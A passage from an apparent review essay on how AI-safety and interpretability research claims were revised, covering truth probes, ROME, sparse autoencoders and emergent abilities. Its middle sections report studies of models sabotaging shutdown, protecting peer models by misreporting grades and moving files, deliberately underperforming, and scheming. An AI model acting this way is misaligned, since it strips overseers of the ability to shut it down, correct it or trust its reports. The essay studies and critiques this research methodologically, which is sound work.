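This refuted the claim that consistency singles out knowledge, but researchers still pursued methods that need no labels. In spring 2023, a team including members of the research group EleutherAI had begun work on a more robust successor, which also required paraphrases of a statement to get similar scores. EleutherAI later published the results and called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. The test used models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The team measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. Their best version scored 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a simple method with labels and 0.611 for a simple method without them.

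By 2025 there were two main approaches. Internal coherence maximisation, the best-known unsupervised successor, searches for a logically consistent set of true/false labels that the model can predict from one another. On small datasets, training a model on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. Easy-to-hard methods instead train on simple questions with known answers, in the hope that the result carries over to difficult ones.

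In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, tested methods of both kinds under less convenient conditions and found none reliable (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*). Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when a character's agreement was added to one of two answers to a maths problem. When a prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

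Imbalanced training data also caused problems. When 99% or 100% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 AUROC at recognising malicious ones. An easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on maths problems. Combining methods helped only partly.

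Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the model, so the full version of internal coherence maximisation might do better. They instead used a prompting technique that needs less compute and that earlier work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy. Their results leave unsupervised elicitation unsolved, but researchers now have better tests for it than they did in 2022.

### Locating and editing facts

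The third claim was that researchers could find where a language model stores a fact and use the location to change it. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues argued this in February 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, starts with a sentence that the model completes correctly, such as one that places the Space Needle in Seattle. The researchers add random noise to the model's encoding of "Space Needle" so that it no longer answers "Seattle". They then repeat the noisy run many times, restoring the original activations in one place each time, to see which restorations bring the answer back. Restoring middle-layer activations at the last word of the subject's name had some of the strongest effects.

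They also built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights in one of these layers so that the model gives a new answer. It worked well, which seemed to confirm that the tracing had found where facts are stored.

In January 2023, eleven months later, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing gives the strongest result for that fact. They found almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did. They also tried several variants of the editing task and found tracing informative in one of them, though the choice of layer was still much more informative.

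Both sets of measurements can be right. Tracing shows which activations are enough to restore an answer, while editing shows where changing the weights can override it. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. ROME remained a working way to edit facts, but its success no longer counted as evidence about where facts are stored. Someone choosing a layer to edit would do better to try several and compare the results.

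### What made a correction quick

Public code and models made these corrections possible. Nanda wrote that his project could not have happened without the weights, data and code that Li had released. Hase and colleagues could apply Meng's published method to the same kind of facts. But Burns and colleagues had also released their code, though Roger found major bugs in it, so openness can't explain why CCS took the longest to correct.

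The kind of claim probably mattered more. One good linear probe is enough to refute the claim that Othello-GPT has no linear representation of the board. Meng's work implied a relationship between two things that anyone with the model could measure. CCS was harder to check because there is no answer key for what a model knows. On ordinary questions, the truth usually coincides with what a well-informed character in the text would say, so a highly accurate probe could have found either. Most of Roger's results are also compatible with both explanations. To distinguish them, someone had to build prompts in which truth and another prominent feature did not coincide.

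The Banana and Shed experiment needed only an extra word at the end of each prompt, and the first theorem takes one line to prove. Both were possible with the technology available in December 2022, and only the idea was missing. In the meantime, EleutherAI's team had started to build on the method. Still, people were misled for less than a year, since anyone following the discussion had good reasons for caution by March and stronger ones by May.

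These three cases are also a sample biased in favor of quick follow-ups, because it can't include mistakes that nobody has corrected. Garg's 2026 paper gives some idea of what quick follow-ups can miss. Besides Othello-GPT, it re-examines three influential claims from 2023 and 2024, using baselines that use only the text given to the model. Two of the claims held up at least in part. Probes do find information about the truth of statements that carries over between some datasets. They also find information about the location of places that goes beyond the spelling of their names.

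For places within New York City, though, spelling alone explained 33% of the variation in location, while the published probes explained 22% for a smaller model and 36% for a larger one. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status were 94% to 98% accurate, but a simple classifier that read the words of the conversation was 92% to 98% accurate, so those conversations can't show whether the model represents its users. The baselines required very little computing and no access to the models. Anyone could have run them the week the original papers appeared, but the results came two to three years later.

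## Have quick follow-ups corrected mistaken claims about how models behave?

Claims about behaviour are easier to check than claims about a model's internals, because anyone who can send prompts to a model can change one sentence of a test and rerun it. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models resisted being shut down. The first serious correction came within three months, and a larger study then revised that correction.

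### The first shutdown tests

Palisade announced its results in late May 2025. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 414*, each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems. After the third, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Palisade then counted how often each model sabotaged the shutdown.

When Palisade's prompt gave no instruction about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 prevented its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's codex-mini in 30, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3. When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the count fell to 7 for o3 and 12 for codex-mini. OpenAI's o4-mini prevented it once, and the models from other companies never did. Palisade believed this was the first time anyone had seen AI models prevent their own shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it.

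The result resembled an old prediction that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't finish the job once it is off. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, where very different final goals can all favour the same intermediate steps. But conflicting instructions could also explain the counts, because the user had asked the model to finish the maths problems and to let itself be shut down without interfering, and it couldn't do both.

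### Which instruction comes first

Palisade itself tried clearer wordings and reported in July that they reduced resistance to shutdown without eliminating it. Later that summer, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, for which it built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each prompt. It counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for another problem, a request that triggered the shutdown.

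Gemini allowed the shutdown 7% of the time with no advance warning and 84% of the time when instructed to allow it. Compliance reached 100% when the prompt said that this instruction took precedence over all others and that the model should keep asking for problems.

The 93% figure includes many runs in which Gemini tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which Palisade wouldn't have counted as sabotage. Palisade found that the same model sabotaged the shutdown in 9% of runs when it had no instruction to allow it.

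The team ran two further tests relevant to self-preservation. In one, they told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it still complied with the shutdown request every time. In the other, the request came after Gemini had submitted its answers, so the two tasks did not conflict. Gemini again complied every time, even with the original instructions. o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each test.

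These zeros are strong evidence that resistance is rare under the wordings tested. If a model resists at a true rate $r$, the probability of seeing no resistance in $n$ independent runs is $(1-r)^n$, which falls below 5% once $r$ exceeds about $3/n$. A thousand runs without resistance therefore make a rate above 0.3% unlikely. The zeros are much weaker evidence about other prompts, and Google DeepMind warned that resistance might return in a modified environment.

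Other people soon got similar results. One reader of Palisade's July report rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule, under which a model earned points for solving problems until it received a shutdown notice, and then only for allowing the shutdown. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 100 runs each, and codex-mini resisted once. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, an AI safety course provider, reran Palisade's code on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's tests. It never resisted after the participant switched to DeepMind-style prompts.

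However, Palisade itself found that resistance rose substantially in every model it tested when it told them they would never run again after the shutdown. The reader with the scoring rule added a similar line and saw at most two cases of resistance in 100. So the threat of permanent deletion may matter mainly when the instructions leave the model some room to choose.

### What "ambiguity" explains

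Commenters on DeepMind's post argued at length over whether it had explained the behaviour or only suppressed it. One thought "ambiguity" was the wrong word. In this commenter's view, the model had reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the task, which is exactly the reasoning that worries people. An explicit enough instruction merely outweighed that reasoning, and developers can't write such an instruction in advance for every harmful shortcut.

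A defender of the DeepMind analysis replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would keep it from completing the task it was just given. In the general kind, training has left the model with a lasting tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The defender thought instruction-following and the narrow kind together fully explained the results, and no longer regarded them as evidence for the general kind.

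The critic thought the distinction made little difference to the risk, because a capable model with no lasting drive to stay on could still rediscover the advantages of doing so in every new session. The defender thought it mattered a great deal, because a model that reliably obeys whatever limits its instructions set is much easier to make safe.

Another commenter asked whether a general reminder to obey the user's intent, with no mention of shutdown, would stop the behaviour. Both the commenter and the defender predicted that it wouldn't. The defender argued that the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation, and sometimes concluded that the real test was to get past the shutdown. Because they predicted the same result, running the experiment wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

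A more basic objection was that the original instruction had been clear enough. If you tell someone taking a maths quiz to give up their pen when asked, you don't expect them to hide it. A reply from the DeepMind side compared the set-up to an escape room, where a player might take an announcement that the game is ending as part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite being told to allow shutdown, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. But if the model treated the whole set-up as a puzzle, its behaviour is weak evidence about whether it would resist or allow a real shutdown.

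### The larger study

Palisade's full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), first appeared in September 2025 and came out in a journal the following year. It reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

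Resistance to shutdown varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instruction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when nothing told them to comply. An instruction to comply in the user's message reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

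Surprisingly, models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The 97% figure probably came from putting the instruction there, which is where a developer would normally put a safety rule.

The study limits DeepMind's conclusion without overturning it. DeepMind had eliminated resistance in three models. Grok 4 wasn't one of them, but its resistance almost vanished under the strongest wording, which is hard to reconcile with a powerful survival drive. Thorstad reads most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. He also points out that this is one study of one task, in which nothing harmful depended on the shutdown. I would add that a single badly behaved model can matter a lot if many people use it.

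By this stage, the two groups nearly agreed on the immediate cause. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' study attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, and DeepMind had found that the resistance disappeared when the task was complete.

### Models protecting other models

The next round began in spring 2026, when a team led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that models also act to protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, each model had a job, such as grading another model's work, and doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The team measured how often the first model misreported the results, interfered with the shutdown or moved the other model's files to safety. All eight models did some of these things, at rates of up to 99%.

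DeepMind's explanation doesn't transfer easily to this case. Song told Kahn that the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing a goal, and that her team didn't know what caused the behavior (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when another model was present, 31% of the time on average compared with 1% when it was alone.

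*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication that followed within months, tested five of the models. In most scenarios it found the same direction of effect, with models protecting peers more when they had a history of working well together. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Song's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up and couldn't reproduce its own earlier numbers either, possibly because Google had changed something behind the interface.

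The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Models protected the human about as much as they had protected the other model. Loyalty among AIs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't explain why models put a colleague ahead of their instructions.

### Emergent abilities

Two older disputes about how behaviour changes as models grow have had longer to settle. In June 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on some arithmetic tasks until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous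 ability might appear with equally little warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in April 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from the metric. Suppose an answer has $L$ symbols and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is

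$$p^L$$

For a ten-symbol answer, raising $p$, the chance of getting each symbol right, from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the score from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The skill improves steadily, but the score on a test that accepts only perfect answers stays near zero and then jumps.

When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the right option ranked first. The team then produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

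Wei's team had raised this possibility in its original paper but doubted that metrics could explain everything. Wei later added that for arithmetic the harsh metric is often the one people care about, since an almost correct sum is wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until a model's general prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smoother metrics.

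The critique established that a sudden jump in a score needn't reflect a sudden change in the model, but it didn't make abilities easy to forecast. In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues showed that multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as the right one.

### Inverse scaling

The second dispute concerned tasks on which larger models did worse. In 2022, Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and others ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find such tasks, hoping they would reveal problems that making models larger wouldn't fix. They chose eleven. In one, called hindsight neglect, a model had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds. Wise bets always won and foolish ones always lost in the prompt's worked examples, but the test questions reversed this pattern. Larger models were more likely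 to judge the test bets by their results.

The organisers announced the first four winning tasks in September 2022. By November, Wei and colleagues at Google had tested a larger model and found that performance on some of the tasks fell and then recovered as models grew, a pattern they called U-shaped scaling. Perez objected that they had changed some of the tasks, for example by adding a worked example where the original had none, which could itself have helped the model. The final version of Wei's paper covers all eleven tasks and uses models trained with up to five times as much computation as those in the contest. Six tasks showed U-shaped scaling, four still showed inverse scaling, and one improved steadily. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered every hindsight-neglect question correctly.

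Wei's team suggested that a medium-sized model is just good enough to be distracted by an easier task, while a larger one can ignore it. That explanation fits hindsight neglect well. In their 2023 report, the organisers accepted that trends could reverse and concluded that results from small models can mislead in both directions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues described another form of inverse scaling, in which models became less accurate on some tasks when they reasoned for longer.

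### Scheming and the ape-language studies

In July 2025, soon after the shutdown results, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised the broader research on scheming to which those results belonged. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared studies of it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

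Attempts to teach apes sign language began with impressive anecdotes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who worked with a chimpanzee called Nim, was also an enthusiast at first. But when he recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence", of sixteen signs, was a repetitive request for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

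Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in scheming research: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories of what would count as scheming, and exaggerated interpretations. They cite the well-known story that GPT-4 tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, a model told to underperform did so, as an obedient model also would.

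Critics attributed shutdown resistance to contradictory instructions. They argued that a model told to recommend one dessert but informed that another is better might also waver, and that nobody would call that an existential risk. DeepMind's control experiment soon supported their explanation of the cause. But the analogy understates the finding, because Palisade was counting cases where a model identified an obstacle and acted against it, which wavering between desserts doesn't require.

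A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. The researcher agreed that good controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave of its own accord, but argued that they matter less in red-teaming, where researchers search for failures, because one clear example is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher rejected the complaint about describing models in terms of beliefs and desires. Summerfield's team had compared a model to an actor playing a villain. The researcher replied that if a model plays a character, it makes sense to describe what the character wants, and that users mostly deal with that character.

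Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, thought the recommendations were hard to dispute and that people disagreed about how far the criticisms applied and how much they mattered. He worried that a test that can't distinguish scheming from obedience will lead scarce researchers to work on the wrong problem. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts many of the methodological criticisms but still finds the observed behaviour concerning, and proposes monitoring real incidents alongside experiments.

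Later experiments added more of the missing controls. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, varied the prompt, the available tools and the incentives separately in four realistic settings. Scheming rates were close to zero by default, and the highest was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro in one setting. Adding a passage from the prompt of a commercial AI browser raised that rate to 59%, and removing a single tool then reduced it to 7%. *SchemeArena* (2026) likewise found that an explicit long-term goal was the main driver, raising rates to 74–81% in four models. This is good evidence that instructions strongly affect scheming, but it is only partly reassuring because developers do give their agents goals.

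Corrections can also be overstated. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, by Gerson and Aditya (March 2026), examined a test in which models deliberately did badly at arithmetic after reading that a high score would prevent their deployment. Clarifying what the user wanted reduced the rate of this behaviour from 31.6% to 0% in o3 and from about 60% to 4% in DeepSeek R1. Gerson and Aditya concluded that confusion fully explained the behaviour. When a commenter on the related post *Why did my model do that?* disputed this for o3, one of the authors regretted the strong wording because they couldn't read o3's full reasoning.

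### Verdicts on tests, narrower claims about models

Quick follow-ups have come close to settling what several tests can show. Palisade's maths problems are poor evidence of an innate survival drive, and a jump in exact-match accuracy is poor evidence of a jump in ability. The follow-ups have mostly produced narrower claims about the models themselves, such as that Grok 4 resists shutdown under some instructions and hardly ever under others. Developers can still act on these claims. But it is nearly as unclear as it was in May 2025 whether more capable systems will resist shutdown for reasons of their own.

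Correcting these claims is difficult partly because the models under study keep changing. Othello-GPT is the same network it was in 2022, so corrections to claims about its internals can accumulate. But a rate of shutdown resistance applies to a particular model, prompt and measure, and companies replace their models every few months. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, a 2026 proposal from the group Second Look Research, calls for repeating important experiments on each new model, at a cost of up to about $5,000 per paper. A commenter pointed out that some tests can't simply be repeated, because newer models were trained on text about them and respond to the same scenarios with suspicion.

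## What did the wave of work on sparse autoencoders settle?

Researchers took about 18 months, from autumn 2023 to spring 2025, to conclude that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a poor way to detect things they could already name, and that conclusion has held. In the same period, they also concluded that SAEs were poor at controlling what a model writes, which now looks too harsh. It is still unclear how good SAEs are at finding things nobody thought to look for.

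### How researchers train an SAE

A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model stores each concept as a pattern across many activations, and that these patterns overlap, which lets the model store more concepts than it has activations. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the patterns.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder converts the activations $x$ into a long list of strengths $z$, one for each item in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each item's pattern by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

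$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Sparsity makes sense because the internet covers a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few.

Researchers call each item in the dictionary a feature. To find out what a feature means, they read the texts in which it is strongest, or ask a language model to read them and write a label.

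The penalty also weakens strong features and removes faint ones. Suppose one feature represents a pattern of strength $a$. The feature strength $z$ that minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a pattern of strength 3 comes out as 2.5, and one of strength 0.4 disappears. Later versions enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets a feature to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

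Sparse autoencoder training also has no unique right answer. *Methodological disaster zone* (Christopher Potts, 2026), the annotated lyrics of a song about quarrels in interpretability, points out that the sparsity penalty is the same whether one feature represents a concept or several features share it with the same total strength.

### The hope and the rush

In autumn 2023, two teams reported that SAEs trained on small language models had features with clear meanings, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. The greatest hope was that researchers could list all of a model's concepts and check them for signs of danger, a plan known as "enumerative safety". Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, later wrote that many enthusiasts, perhaps most, had seen SAEs as a step towards it.

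The wave grew quickly in 2024. In May, Anthropic published SAE results from one of its full-sized models and briefly released "Golden Gate Claude", a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one feature. *EIS XIII* (2024) responded that Anthropic had oversold the research. Kantamneni and colleagues list six new SAE designs from between late April and the end of July. On 31 July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

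Most of this work judged SAEs by how well they traded reconstruction error against sparsity, not by whether the features were useful. Potts, who favours a rival family of methods, wrote in August 2024 that the convergence on SAEs seemed premature because they had no record of empirical success. Near the end of the year, Nanda (2024) gave an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, reviewing how well SAEs worked and what their biggest problems were. The large comparisons with simpler methods came between January and March 2025.

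### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting whether a text contains a concept and for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes to push the text towards a concept. It used SAEs from Gemma Scope and 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models.

For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for addressing the user's request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three,

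$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. For detection, the measure was AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
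| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked far better than using an SAE, though SAEs did beat linear probes. For detection, even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, well above the SAE features chosen by their labels.

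The last two rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the trouble with detection. The concepts in the test came from labels that a language model had written for the SAE's features. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best matched their examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. They acknowledged that the SAEs did poorly partly because the labels tended to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

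### Probes under difficult conditions

In a study published in February, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that would favour SAEs. When data are scarce or faulty, an ordinary probe may pick up accidental patterns that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features might avoid.

The study covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations.

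The researchers wanted to know what someone who already had the standard methods would gain from adding SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set and measured it on separate test data. They did this first with only the standard methods, then with SAE probes added. Choosing the best method on the test data would have overstated the benefit of SAE probes, because with many probes to choose from, some will score well by luck.

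With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any setting.

In two further conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear one. The SAE probe did no better than the linear probe when the team flipped up to half of the training labels, and it often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data. In one test of the second condition, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

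Anthropic researchers reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain this. Their own SAE probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of tasks when both used activations from the end of the text. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too.

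### Google DeepMind's test and its change of course

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had a similar hope when they tested probes for detecting harmful requests. If SAE features are the model's real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be unaffected by quirks of the training data and work better in new situations. The team trained on 4,046 examples, validated on 1,014 and tested on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples included jailbreaks and innocent tasks that contained alarming text.

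The results were the opposite of what the team had predicted. Linear probes scored about 0.999 AUROC out of distribution. A probe on the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new requests of the same kind, but did distinctly worse out of distribution.

The public SAEs might have been at a disadvantage because their training data didn't include real chat replies. The team therefore used conversations to train some SAEs from scratch and to give others a little extra training. The two approaches worked about equally well and closed only about half of the gap.

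SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples did so by responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this fault before comparing the probes, so the linear probes benefited from the SAE too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults using ordinary probes.

In late March 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it was giving basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of the negative results of its own test. Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues had also reported negative results, and other researchers had found SAEs worse than simpler methods at making a model forget dangerous biology. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing a particular kind of code.

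Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs weren't useless, that other people should keep studying them, and that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much. They found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and wanted future work to examine their limitations instead of making more small improvements to reconstruction and sparsity.

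### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

Marks objected that these probing experiments didn't test the main hopes for SAEs. In his view, even an SAE that perfectly divided a model's activations into understandable concepts might not produce better probes.

A little algebra supports him. If the reconstruction were perfect, the activations would be a sum of the features' patterns $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant $b$. A linear probe with weights $w$ would then compute

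$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i z_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$$

which is already a weighted sum of feature strengths. A sparse probe computes the same kind of sum but has to leave out most of the features. That restriction helps only if the target depends on a few features, and a vague concept such as harmful intent may not, however good the SAE is.

Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, replied that he had changed his mind because of the evidence as a whole, not just the probing test. In his view, several practical tests had failed, researchers kept finding new defects in SAEs, and the successes were either contrived or limited to discovery. He would have been content if SAE probes had come close to linear probes, but he thought such a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

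Marks's objection doesn't apply to one of the DeepMind team's measurements. The team trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. With a perfect SAE, these probes would have matched probes trained on the original activations. Instead, the probes trained on reconstructions were only 0.002 AUROC worse on familiar kinds of request, but 0.048 worse out of distribution, or 0.039 after the extra chat training. So the SAEs were losing relevant information, which is direct evidence that their description was incomplete.

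Marks accepted that the known defects were evidence against SAEs. But he argued that when a method from outside interpretability performs better, people should lower their expectations of interpretability as a whole. He counted a linear probe as such a method if researchers use it only as a classifier. He also agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of concepts should revise their views a lot. He had never needed such a list himself, because he expected rough interpretability to provide most of the benefits.

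The remaining disagreement was about which problems matter. Marks estimated that perhaps 35% of interpretability's value lies in finding unexpected problems, and most of the rest in overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolate the part you want to change. In one of his experiments, researchers used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought. Another commenter doubted that people would lack the necessary data in practice, since they could put the same effort into creating it.

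### The verdict on steering softens

Four months after *AxBench*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that Wu and colleagues had used the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the model's input, while others cause the model to write about it, and few do both. When Arad's team amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model repeated "school". Amplifying a feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

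Researchers can quickly identify the features that affect what a model writes by turning each one up on a neutral prompt and checking whether the words associated with it become more likely. Wu and colleagues had reported steering scores of 0.191 and 0.140 at two layers of the larger Gemma model. Arad and colleagues raised these to 0.546 and 0.470 by using only the features that passed this check.

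Part of that improvement did not come from the check, because their rerun with all the features had already scored 0.293 and 0.387. The check also removes any concept whose feature fails it, so the new scores cover a more favourable set of concepts than the original scores did.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) posed a stronger challenge to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*, published in May 2026. They replaced the labels written by a language model with tags that people had given to posts on eleven question-and-answer forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features roughly matched AxBench's LoRA score on several forums, though it still did worse than prompting. Arad and colleagues' check made only a modest difference here, which suggests that labelling was the larger problem.

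The comparison with LoRA is less secure than the one with prompting, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and didn't rerun the method on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new, simpler labels than with the old ones, and LoRA might have too. Their approach also needs labelled data, and doing without labels was supposed to be the great advantage of SAEs. They don't recommend their approach for products, and describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model.

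AxBench therefore understated what SAEs can do, but the rebuttals don't show that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a developer needs. Researchers are still working on how to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best method.

### Known and unknown concepts

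In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) attribute the mixed record to how researchers use SAEs. SAEs have done badly at detecting, steering towards or removing concepts that researchers specify in advance, but well at helping them find concepts they don't already know.

In one example, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the features that predicted how much attention each headline received, and had a language model describe those features. This approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, including prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

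Their other main example comes from Anthropic's study of a model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model was planning the rhyme. Experiments that altered the activations confirmed this.

Unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can label the headlines themselves and test the idea without the SAE. Using a feature as a detector doesn't include this separate test, so every error in the feature's output carries into the result.

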